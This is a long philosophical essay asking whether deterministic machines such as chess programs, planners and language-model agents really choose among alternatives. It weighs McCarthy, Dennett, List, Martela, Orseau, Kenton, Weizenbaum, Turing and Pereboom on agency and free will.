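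Drescher argues that a choice can take place even if its outcome was already determined. In his view, choosing is a kind of computation, like adding up a list of numbers, and a machine really does add the numbers even though their total was already determined.

The analogy with addition works as a reply to someone who denies that anything the machine does counts as comparing. It is weaker against an incompatibilist, who thinks that free choice requires more than one possible act but does not think that addition requires more than one possible answer. The analogy assumes that choosing is like adding in this respect, which is the point in dispute.

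Drescher also addresses the fixed past, on which the consequence argument relies. Suppose P is true of the state of the universe a billion years ago if that state, together with the laws of physics, leads to his right hand being up now. If he wants P to have been true, he need only raise his hand. He doesn't claim that this changes or causes anything in the past, but he says he has exactly as much choice about whether P was true as about whether to raise his hand. Van Inwagen could agree that Drescher has a choice about both or neither, and conclude that he has no choice about his hand. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is more confident that people can't have a choice about the past or that they do have a choice about raising their hands.

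### What a planner means by "could"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, argues that a deterministic agent needs to believe it could do several things in order to work out what to do, even though this belief seems mistaken if it will do only one. He starts with a planner, one of the simplest kinds of AI program. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. The planner keeps a collection of states that it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. Once the collection includes the goal, the planner has a plan.

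Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain has a planning process of this kind, and that people experience the label "reachable" as "I could do that". The planner has to label actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search, and it labels other states as reachable if some action leads to them. In this sense, a man who will never step off a cliff still could if he wanted to, even though it may be physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never settle on wanting to. Yudkowsky says that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they translate this as "all actions except one are impossible", which seems to contradict the several options they find when planning.

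The planner has to treat several actions as open because it can't know which one it will take until it has compared them. It works out that X would follow if it output action A and that Y would follow if it output B. Only then can it rank Y above X and return B. McCarthy (2000) had made the same point about a program that decides by reasoning. He argued that because the program has not yet computed what it will do, it is right to consider that it can do anything that some sequence of its outputs would bring about. Yudkowsky goes further and says that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. The tic-tac-toe table is a limited counterexample, since something had to compare the moves before anyone could fill in the table.

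Neither argument applies to everything with more than one conceivable future. David McAllester, in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), says that a chess program has options before it finishes calculating, in the sense that several moves are legal. A reader replied that by this standard a thrown rock has the option of going one way or another. McAllester's definition is open to that reply because it mentions only the legal moves. Unlike the rock, a planner represents where each action would lead, and those representations affect what it does.

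McCarthy also defined "can" in a way that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Suppose a machine has a counter that starts at 0 and two parts that feed numbers into it, a sender and a reserve. The sender transmits a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick, while the reserve always transmits 0. The counter goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 4, and never reads 1. To find out what the sender can do, we cut its output wire and feed in our own signals. If we feed in a 1 at the first tick, the counter reads 1, so the sender can make the counter read 1, but won't. If we cut the reserve's wire instead, the 2 still arrives from the sender, so the reserve can't make the counter read 1.

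On this definition, what a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints and move them as we like, he can jump over a building. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned. If we cut further in, so that we control what he decides but not what he knows, he can't dial a secret telephone number. Lehrer's man with the horror of red sugar balls can take one if the cut is at the nerves, but perhaps can't if it is deeper. In the last sense in the series, a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy calls this sense superfluous, but thinks each of the others is useful somewhere. *Decision theory*, a post about causal models, similarly describes at least three plausible ways to represent the actions an agent "could" take.

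Supposing a different output raises an unsolved problem. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers an agent that has read its own source code. If that code returns X given certain observations, then to consider Y the agent must suppose that the same code returns Y given the same observations. This is as incoherent as supposing that 17 and 25 make 43. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes functional decision theory, which depends on such suppositions because under it agents ask what would happen if their decision algorithm gave different outputs. Drescher admitted that a fully convincing case for his view would need a theory of what "would be the case if", and that his talk did not provide one. This gap is a problem for theories of rational decision, but less of one for the claim that machines compare alternatives, because a chess program tries out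 moves on a simulated board and never has to suppose anything about its own code.

### Alternatives represented and alternatives present

The philosophers Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman had each argued that AI would show how free action can fit into a scientific picture of the world. Fisher (not John Martin Fischer, who wrote about reasons-responsiveness) disagreed in *A note on free will and artificial intelligence* (1983). According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument*, he accepted that computers might come to plan and act with purposes, much as Boden and Sloman expected. But he argued that this would not help explain free action, because any true explanation of an act relies on deterministic causal laws, and if those laws necessitate an act, there is no sense in which the agent could have done otherwise.

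The claim that explanation requires deterministic laws is doubtful, since physicists explain radioactive decay with laws that give only probabilities. But the objection doesn't need that claim, because an ordinary chess program is deterministic. Applied to the view in this section, the objection is that the program can represent alternatives without there being any. People can do this too. A driver might carefully compare the bridge with the ferry and decide on the ferry, unaware that the bridge closed an hour ago and the ferry was the only route available.

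McCarthy's wire-cutting test shows that she could not have crossed the closed bridge, because no sequence of steering-wheel movements would have taken her across. If the bridge had been open, some sequence would have, and only her own comparison of the routes would have kept her from crossing. Similarly, only the intact chess program's own comparison keeps it from playing A. The program therefore has more than a representation of alternatives, so the objection fails if it means that nothing outside the program's calculations corresponds to its list of moves.

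Fisher could answer, as incompatibilists answer Taylor and Dennett, that the test changes the situation, because we get a different result only by cutting a wire that was in fact intact. That is correct, and nothing in McCarthy, Drescher or Yudkowsky refutes it. They describe how deliberate choice works in a deterministic system, and an incompatibilist can accept the whole description and still deny that the choice is free. *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* similarly separates the abstract idea of indeterministic free will from the decision making we observe in people, and holds that the observed decision making doesn't support the abstract idea. In any case, Fisher's argument gives no reason to treat machines differently from people. According to the university's summary, he first denies that people can act freely and then infers that machines can't either.

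### Practised action

Skill raises another difficulty for this view. A learner driver who sees a ball roll into the road may think about whether to brake or swerve, while an experienced driver brakes at once. According to McCarthy, the purpose of practice is often to replace the comparison of consequences with a faster, automatic reaction. He accepts that much human action therefore doesn't involve free will in his sense. It follows that the experienced driver didn't choose to brake, although the learner did, and that people choose less as they become more skilled.

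Skill also limits what people compare when they do stop to think. An International Master who commented on *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* recalled that McAllester could hardly believe him when he said he usually considered two or three moves in a position. The master wondered whether his brain unconsciously took in every legal move. If it didn't, by McCarthy's criterion he chose among two or three moves, while a much weaker program that tried every legal move chose among thirty.

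McCarthy can accept this because he leaves praise and blame out of his theory. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to assign responsibility, since we praise a surgeon for movements she no longer thinks about and blame a driver for speeding out of habit. List, who doesn't credit a chess computer with free will, says that when we explain what a person did by their beliefs and desires, we assume that they evaluated their options, whether slowly and deliberately or in a fast, "instinctive" way. But if a fast evaluation can consist of retrieving what practice has stored, it is harder to say why looking up a move in a table doesn't count as evaluation.

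A better line might depend on what the system can do when the stored response no longer fits. The experienced driver who finds her usual road flooded begins to compare other routes. A program with only a table can't compare moves, so it has no move if the position isn't in the table. On this criterion, a practised act would count as chosen if the agent was able to compare consequences at the time, whether or not she did. McCarthy himself says that essentially his criterion is used in an older legal test of insanity, under which a court decides whether the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts. The court can decide this without asking whether he stopped to work anything out.

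## The test of whether talk of choice explains a system best

McCarthy decided whether a system chooses by looking at how it works inside, while Daniel Dennett started with an outsider who wants to predict what the system will do. The outsider can take one of three stances. From the physical stance, she predicts the system's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics, as she would for a falling stone. From the design stance, she relies on the purpose its maker gave it, so she expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing how its circuits work. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true.

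Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without look-ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. By McCarthy's criterion, a network that goes straight from a position to a move may not be choosing, so the two approaches can give different results for the same machine.

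Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. He therefore treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists explain a great deal by supposing that gravity exists, which is evidence that it does. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but having the licence is not the same as being able to drive.

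Dennett's and List's views can differ when the evidence is misleading. A toy dog might chase a ball around a park because a man behind a hedge is steering it by radio. Assuming that the dog wants the ball would predict its movements very well. Taken literally, Dennett's definition makes the dog an intentional system, but List can say that the prediction succeeded for some other reason and that the dog has no goals.

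People who study language models often take the intentional stance for practical reasons. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, calls it practically indispensable for evaluating these models by their behaviour. Another post, *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, defends using it while remaining agnostic about whether the models have minds. List's argument also has to infer from the stance's usefulness that the system has a real capacity. How safe that inference is depends on whether another explanation would work just as well.

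### Intention, options and control

List extends this reasoning from agency to free will. In his view, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, and we should believe it meets them if we have good explanatory reasons to describe it that way.

The first condition is intentional agency, which means acting toward goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. Neither definition mentions consciousness, which he treats separately. Critics object that language models give inconsistent answers to different users and so have no stable beliefs. List answers with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that accurate internal representations of the world might help a network predict text. Training could therefore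 produce something that plays the role of belief, even though nobody aimed for it. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

The second condition is that the agent has alternative possibilities. List argues that anyone who gives an intentional explanation already assumes this. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them, and picked one on that basis. If the explanation succeeds, we have reason to accept that assumption, at least about what is possible at the level of agents. An incompatibilist will reply that this shows only that describing people as having options is useful, which neither side disputes.

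The third condition, causal control, requires that the agent's mental states be the difference-making causes of its actions. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without it, the person would not have done what they did.
2. With it, the person would have done the same thing even if the situation had been slightly different.

List's example is raising his arm in a committee to vote "yes". Without the intention to vote "yes", he would have kept his arm down, and with it, he would still have raised his arm in a slightly warmer room or a different chair. The intention therefore passes the test. The exact state of his neurons at that moment fails the first counterfactual, because if it had been slightly different, he would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm. List concludes that the intention explains the action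 better than the microscopic state does. In a knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, the leg kicks regardless of what the patient intends.

We can test an AI agent in the same way. In the earlier example, an agent whose goal was to get its user to Leeds on Friday found no seats on the train and searched for a bus. If we change the goal to a trip to York and restart the agent from the same point, it should stop searching for buses to Leeds. If we keep the goal and change the random seed or the wording of the request, it should still search for them in nearly every run. If both happen, the goal is the difference-making cause of the search, and the seed is not, because most other seeds would have led to the same action.

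The result is different for the single word "bus", which the language model produced at temperature one. With the same prompt, and therefore the same goal if the prompt gave it one, the model would have said "train" about six times in ten, so the second counterfactual fails. The seed made the difference between the two words. Kokko worried that openness at the level of agents might be mere randomness, and List's third condition excludes at least this simple case.

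A system can pass both counterfactual tests without being an agent. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on in a room at 18. It would not have done so if set to 15, and when set to 20 it would do so in any other room at 18. The setting controls the heating just as the intention controls the arm. The difference between the two cases must therefore come from the first condition, which requires the setting to be a desire and not merely a number that works like one.

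### Voyager and Spitenik

List doesn't claim that any current system meets his three conditions, but Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, claims that some do. His 2025 paper applies the conditions to two systems.

Martela's first system is Voyager, a program presented in *Voyager* (2023) that plays the building and exploration game Minecraft. According to *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024), Voyager's automatic curriculum proposes tasks and the language model GPT-4 writes code to carry them out, so the program keeps exploring and developing new skills. Martela's second system, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* says he gave it the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

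Martela argues that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain how either system behaves is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have what he calls functional free will. He adds in his abstract, reproduced in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025), that this doesn't imply that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which an agent's intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect.

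List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but rejects this distinction. Calling free will "functional" may suggest that it is a lesser kind and that real free will would have to be physical. List thinks free will belongs only to the level of agents, so he would drop the adjective. If he is right, people don't have physical free will either, and Martela's phrase doesn't distinguish Voyager from a human player.

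The evidence for Martela's conclusion is thin. He made Spitenik up, so it can show only what we would say about a drone that behaved as he describes. Voyager exists, but the account of its curriculum and code-writing component is a viable explanation from the design stance. That account doesn't cover which code GPT-4 will write on a given occasion. For that, "it is trying to get iron and has no pickaxe" is probably a better guide than anything one could say about the network's weights. It is therefore reasonable to claim that talk of choice is the best explanation of some of Voyager's behaviour, but calling it the "only viable" one is too strong. The Debrief reports that Martela examined only these two systems, although he thinks his approach applies broadly to generative AI agents.

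### Feasible for whom?

List does not credit a chess computer with free will. The computer considers the legal moves and takes the one that scores best, so one could describe it as a simple agent making a choice. One could also describe it as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a function that assigns each position its successor. This description includes no goals or options, and List thinks it explains the computer's behaviour equally well. The same is true of a thermostat, which we can treat as a mechanical device or as something that "believes" the room is too cold. He proposes crediting a system with free will only if describing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so.

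McCarthy also denied choice to the thermostat but granted it to the chess program, because the program works out the results of its moves and compares them. List knows that the program does this but thinks it isn't enough, since we can explain the program without mentioning it.

It is not clear that we can explain a chess computer without talk of choice. We would need to write down the function from positions to successors, and a table of every position, like the one for tic-tac-toe, would be impossibly long for chess. The obvious short version is "play the move with the highest score", which brings back the goal and the options. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue that this still describes the computer as choosing. He could reply that the program's code is itself a complete description without goals. But so are a language model's weights and sampling code, which fully determine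 its output. If such a description is enough to disqualify the chess computer, it should disqualify every program.

List says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without intentions is practically infeasible, we can credit it with free will as we do a human being. But whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is giving it. A programmer can follow a chess program's code, while an opponent who has never seen the code will do much better by assuming that the program wants to win. Or suppose researchers find a short mechanical description of a language model that nobody could explain that way before. The model hasn't changed, so it would be odd if their discovery took away its free will. By List's test, people could lose their free will in the same way if neuroscience went far enough.

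List's realism allows him to reply that the capacity was there all along and only our evidence has changed. This is a good reply, but it limits what he can conclude about the chess computer. If the need for an intentional explanation is only evidence of free will, the lack of such a need doesn't show that free will is absent. It only gives us a reason not to credit the computer with free will.

He could instead rely on the word "superior". An intentional explanation might remain the best one even if others were feasible, because it picks out the causes that make a difference. This would protect human free will from progress in neuroscience, and it would also support the claim that the chess computer chooses. If a programmer halves the value that the program assigns to its queen, the program starts to exchange the queen in many positions for pieces it would previously have refused. That value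 is a difference-making cause of its play, just as an intention is a difference-making cause of a vote.

The result of the feasibility test therefore depends mostly on the observer. The test of difference-making causes measures something in the system, but it is hard to apply strictly while still excluding the chess computer. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency without reference to an observer, as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This definition is close to McCarthy's criterion and covers both natural and artificial agents.

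### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described in either way. The question is which kind of description predicts its behaviour better. Let *M*_d be the probability that the device models, taken together, give to what the system did, and *M*_g the probability that the agent models give to it. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

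P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner makes five moves between pieces of furniture. Under the device model, the robot goes straight on with probability 0.7 and in each of the three other directions with probability 0.1. Under the agent model, the robot is heading for one of four places, all equally likely, and takes the shortest route with probability 0.9 at each step. The robot goes straight on three times and turns twice, and all five moves lie on the only shortest route to its charger.

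The device model gives these moves a probability of 0.7³ × 0.1², or about 0.0034. If the robot was heading for the charger, the agent model gives them 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. We divide this by four to get 0.148, because the destination wasn't specified in advance. (The other three destinations fit so badly that they add almost nothing.) The probability that the robot is an agent is then 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.0034), or about 0.98.

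Suppose the charger had been straight ahead and the robot had gone straight on five times. The agent model would still give this behaviour a probability of 0.148, but the device model would give it 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and the probability that the robot was an agent would fall to 0.47. The robot might still have been steering for its charger, but we can't tell from behaviour that a simple reaction predicts equally well.

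In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device models reacted to the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. Their agent models headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Score of device models | Score of agent models | Probability of an agent |
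|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 0.999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The difference of 6.85 in the first row means that the agent models gave the route about 940 times the probability that the device models did. The second row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient, since a goal still explained a wandering route to a hard-to-reach balloon much better than reactions to walls did. The device models predicted the path better when the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. In the second of these cases, a rule for turning predicts the path better than the idea that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

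In another trial, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then went to a different one. The device models scored 64.5 and the agent models that kept the same goal throughout scored 92.1, so with those models the triangle would have counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent models to change goals occasionally. Their score improved from 92.1 to 30.3, and the same path now made the triangle an agent with near certainty. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on which models are allowed. They describe it as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

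The observer's computing power matters too. A device model can contain a program that works out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then produces that behavior. For an observer with unlimited computing power, such a program adds only a fixed amount to the length of the description, so talking about goals can never have an advantage greater than that amount. An observer who has to keep calculations short gains much more from treating the system as an agent. This supports the suspicion that List's "infeasible" refers partly to our own limits. The same point applies when we explain other people, whom we also cannot hope to predict neuron by neuron.

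### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, it stops the water perfectly, and a method that looks for behaviour that serves a goal could mistake it for an agent. The method also has trouble with very simple systems. If a system only ever goes left or right once, the description of its behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it.

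"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that determines what it does given what it observes) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit does qualify, because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

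The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, where the second term is the chance that it slips left and the cheese is there. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3, so it should try to go right.

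An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse still tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually carries the mouse the wrong way. Either switch is evidence that the mouse went right because of where going right would lead.

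The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. She arranges for the cheese to appear whichever square the mouse reaches, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. This experiment is more informative than watching the mouse run to the right a hundred times, because a mouse that always turned right would do the same.

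By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that engineers train by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the system's policy. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy doesn't adapt. They infer that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. People also have a history that formed them, but we don't need to include it to count them as agents, because they usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed.

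Telling an AI agent about a change may be enough too. Suppose we add a note to the booking agent's record that, because of a fault, the website's "cancel" button now confirms bookings. If the agent then presses "cancel" to book the seat, it has adapted to a change in what its action does, although its weights haven't changed. If it keeps pressing "confirm" because people in its training data did, it fails the test. Under this definition, an experimenter could find that the same model is an agent in some tasks and not in others. Kenton and colleagues describe people similarly, as almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

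The definition gives some support to McCarthy when applied to chess. Suppose that stalemate now counts as a win for the player who delivers it. A programmer can change one line in the part of a look-ahead program that scores finished games, and the program will choose its moves differently wherever the new rule matters. A program that looks up its moves in a table has no such line, so someone would have to recalculate the table. It is debatable, though, whether editing the line informs the program of a new rule or creates a new program.

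*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition under the name "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the formal method behind it. Kenton and colleagues use some variables for events, such as where the mouse ends up, and others for the mechanisms behind those events, such as how slippery the ice is. Their algorithm finds an agent in a causal model that includes the mechanism variables, but finds none in essentially the same model written without them. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller has included.

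### Where the system ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. In their view, deciding whether a system has each of these properties requires a prior commitment that facts about the system don't settle. They call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

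Whether a system passes the test depends on where we draw its boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it. The toy dog in the park is not the source of its movements, but the larger system that includes the man with the radio control is. The thermostat failed Kenton's test on its own but passed when considered together with its designers.

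Abel and colleagues mention that, for a program that uses a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its pseudo-random generator, or around only the last few layers. The choice of boundary affects whether a machine could have done otherwise in the same situation. If a language model's random generator is inside the boundary, the same input and internal state always produce the same word. If the generator is outside, each random number is one more input, and a model in the same internal state can produce "bus" on one occasion and "train" on another.

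The other three properties also leave room for choice. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves just as it would if that were its goal, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A fixed program that responds differently to different inputs adapts if any change in its output is enough, but not if we count the whole rule from inputs to outputs as one unchanging behaviour. Someone who says that a machine "only ever follows its program" is using the second standard, by which a person whose brain obeys fixed laws might not adapt either.

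Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Their argument is philosophical, and they give neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. A result can also be relative to a frame without being a matter of taste. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and 50 would be wrong for either. Likewise, it is true that the thermostat alone doesn't adapt to a cooler and that its designers would have. Abel and colleagues also suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, which they see as a natural extension of Dennett's intentional stance. That would make some frames better than others, but it would raise again the question of whose predictions count.

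Frame-dependence does require a comparison between people and machines to use similar boundaries for both. List says that if an AI system has free will, that free will belongs to the whole system the computer implements, just as we attribute free will to a human being and not to her brain as a physical organ. A language model without its memory, tools or instructions is closer to a piece of brain tissue than to a person. Finding that the bare network doesn't pursue anything therefore doesn't settle whether the booking agent does.

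## Arguments that people choose and machines do not

Anyone who believes that people choose and machines don't has to name something that people have and machines lack. Determinism can't be that difference, because the consequence argument has the same form for a judge as for a chess program. Critics have proposed several other differences. Engineers could remove some by building machines differently. Others may be permanent, but they affect only free choice, not a machine's ability to compare alternatives.

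### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that someone could ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum concluded that computers should never make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

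Suppose a program scores prisoners for early release by their age, record and conduct. Two prisoners have the same score, but one has a daughter who is dying. A member of a parole board can see that this matters without having a rule about dying daughters, but the program can't take it into account because it has no data on prisoners' families. In this case, judgement differs from calculation over a fixed list of factors.

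A language model has no such list. If the prisoner's file mentions the daughter, those words affect the output, though no programmer wrote a rule for how much. The network only does arithmetic, but neurons only exchange electrical and chemical signals, and nobody concludes from this that the parole board isn't making a choice. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ChatGPT and ELIZA, describes Weizenbaum as concerned with the irreducibility of human thought to logical functions. That seems a better objection to programs whose authors wrote the reasoning as rules than to networks that learned from text.

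People may also use judgement to decide which goal to pursue. In *Free will and algorithms*, Calì imagines a chess champion who loses on purpose to a talented young opponent, and asks whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have done the same. Someone could have programmed it to play a random move, but the champion doesn't play at random. Deep Blue couldn't have lost in the champion's way because all its comparisons served its only goal, winning. A program that also had the goal of encouraging its opponent could compare a win with a loss and rank the loss higher.

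Weizenbaum doesn't deny that machines can choose deliberately, since what he calls deciding includes deliberate choice. He presents machines' lack of judgement as permanent, but the parole example supports this only for programs of a certain design. Compassion may be different if it requires feeling, because whether machines can feel depends on whether they can be conscious. His conclusion about what computers should do could stand in any case, since one might think a prisoner is owed a decision by someone who can imagine being in prison, however well a machine would decide.

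### Doing only what one is told

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Three computing pioneers discussed her remark on BBC radio in May 1951, and *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) records that each reached a different verdict. Douglas Hartree accepted it, because the machine carries out the programmer's instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman compared the machine to a train that goes to Crewe or Macclesfield depending on how the points are set, and warned that talk of machines "choosing alternatives" could mislead. But he had reservations about Lovelace's remark because, he said, even a program of moderate length can produce calculations whose course its author can't predict.

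In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing agreed that a machine in working order can do only what we order it to do, but denied that we must know what we are ordering. A gardener can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author hadn't anticipated, Turing was inclined to say the machine had originated something.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. A critic can say that the surprise only shows the limits of the programmer's foresight. Delarivière's *Artificial Free Will* describes a strict version of this criticism by Selmer Bringsjord. In Bringsjord's version, a program originates something only if it reliably does what nobody programmed it to do, and even its designer cannot explain this by its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. By that standard, a poet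 would not have originated a poem if a complete neuroscience could explain it from her brain and memories.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argue that a program merely passes on its programmer's commitments. Delarivière objects that they never explain how people originate their own commitments. He agrees with Dennett that Deep Blue deserves the credit for beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because it found the winning moves. We can congratulate its designers, just as we can congratulate Kasparov's teachers on his wins.

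Part of the trouble with the complaint that a machine only does what you tell it to do is that "tell" has two meanings. Turing's 1950 paper separates rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, which govern a person's body whether or not she knows them. Code is like a law of behaviour. A machine can't disobey its code, just as a driver can't disobey the laws that govern her neurons. So it is understandable that Donald MacKay, quoted in Zambak's *Free Will and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), called the complaint "virtually a tautology". An instruction in a prompt is more like a rule of conduct, because a language model may fail to follow it even when the hardware and code are working correctly.

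As Turing said, Lovelace's remark describes how people used computers, not a limit on what computers could do. It is also more about who deserves credit for a choice than about whether the machine compared alternatives, since a machine can compare them even when it does so on someone's instructions.

Turing also said in his broadcast that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He suggested two ways to reconcile these facts. Perhaps everyone's feeling of free will is an illusion, or perhaps people really have free will but nobody can tell this from their behaviour. In the second case, a machine that imitated a person perfectly would still be a sham. He didn't know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. He didn't mention a third, compatibilism, which holds that the feeling could be accurate even if the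 behaviour is determined.

In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) nevertheless finds an unusual form of compatibilism in Turing's writings. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" because whether we see it in something depends partly on our own state of mind and training. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game, much as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. She thinks his remarks on free will take the same approach. But Turing also said that one person might find a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not. If free will works this way, it depends on the observer, as List's feasibility test does.

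### Goals that somebody else put there

Kant thought that if a person's acts were wholly determined in time, he would be an automaton built and wound up by a "supreme artist". The immediate causes of his movements would be inside him, but the highest cause would be "in an alien hand" (quoted in Calì). With a machine, we often know that the outside cause was its developers. They chose what the training would reward, so a critic may say that the resulting goals are theirs and not the machine's.

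Derk Pereboom's four cases are about a person, Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for his own advantage. In every case Plum thinks it over, endorses his desire to kill her and would respond to some reasons not to.

1. Neuroscientists control his brain by radio and produce the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since.
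3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and his genes and circumstances led him to reason this way.

Pereboom imagines a series of cases about a man called Plum. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum by radio, and Pereboom expects us to agree that he isn't responsible for what he does. In the last, Plum has had an ordinary upbringing. Pereboom can find no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last case either.

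Training a language model most resembles the case in which Plum is programmed at the beginning of his life. But a critic who uses this comparison against machines has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to ordinary people. The obvious explanation is that the last case is the only one in which nobody shaped Plum to be selfish. Pereboom answers that Plum would seem no more responsible if the radio signals came from a machine that had formed by accident. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction, starting with the ordinary Plum. If we aren't sure that determinism excuses him, and the cases don't differ in any relevant way, we have no reason to be sure that programming excuses him.

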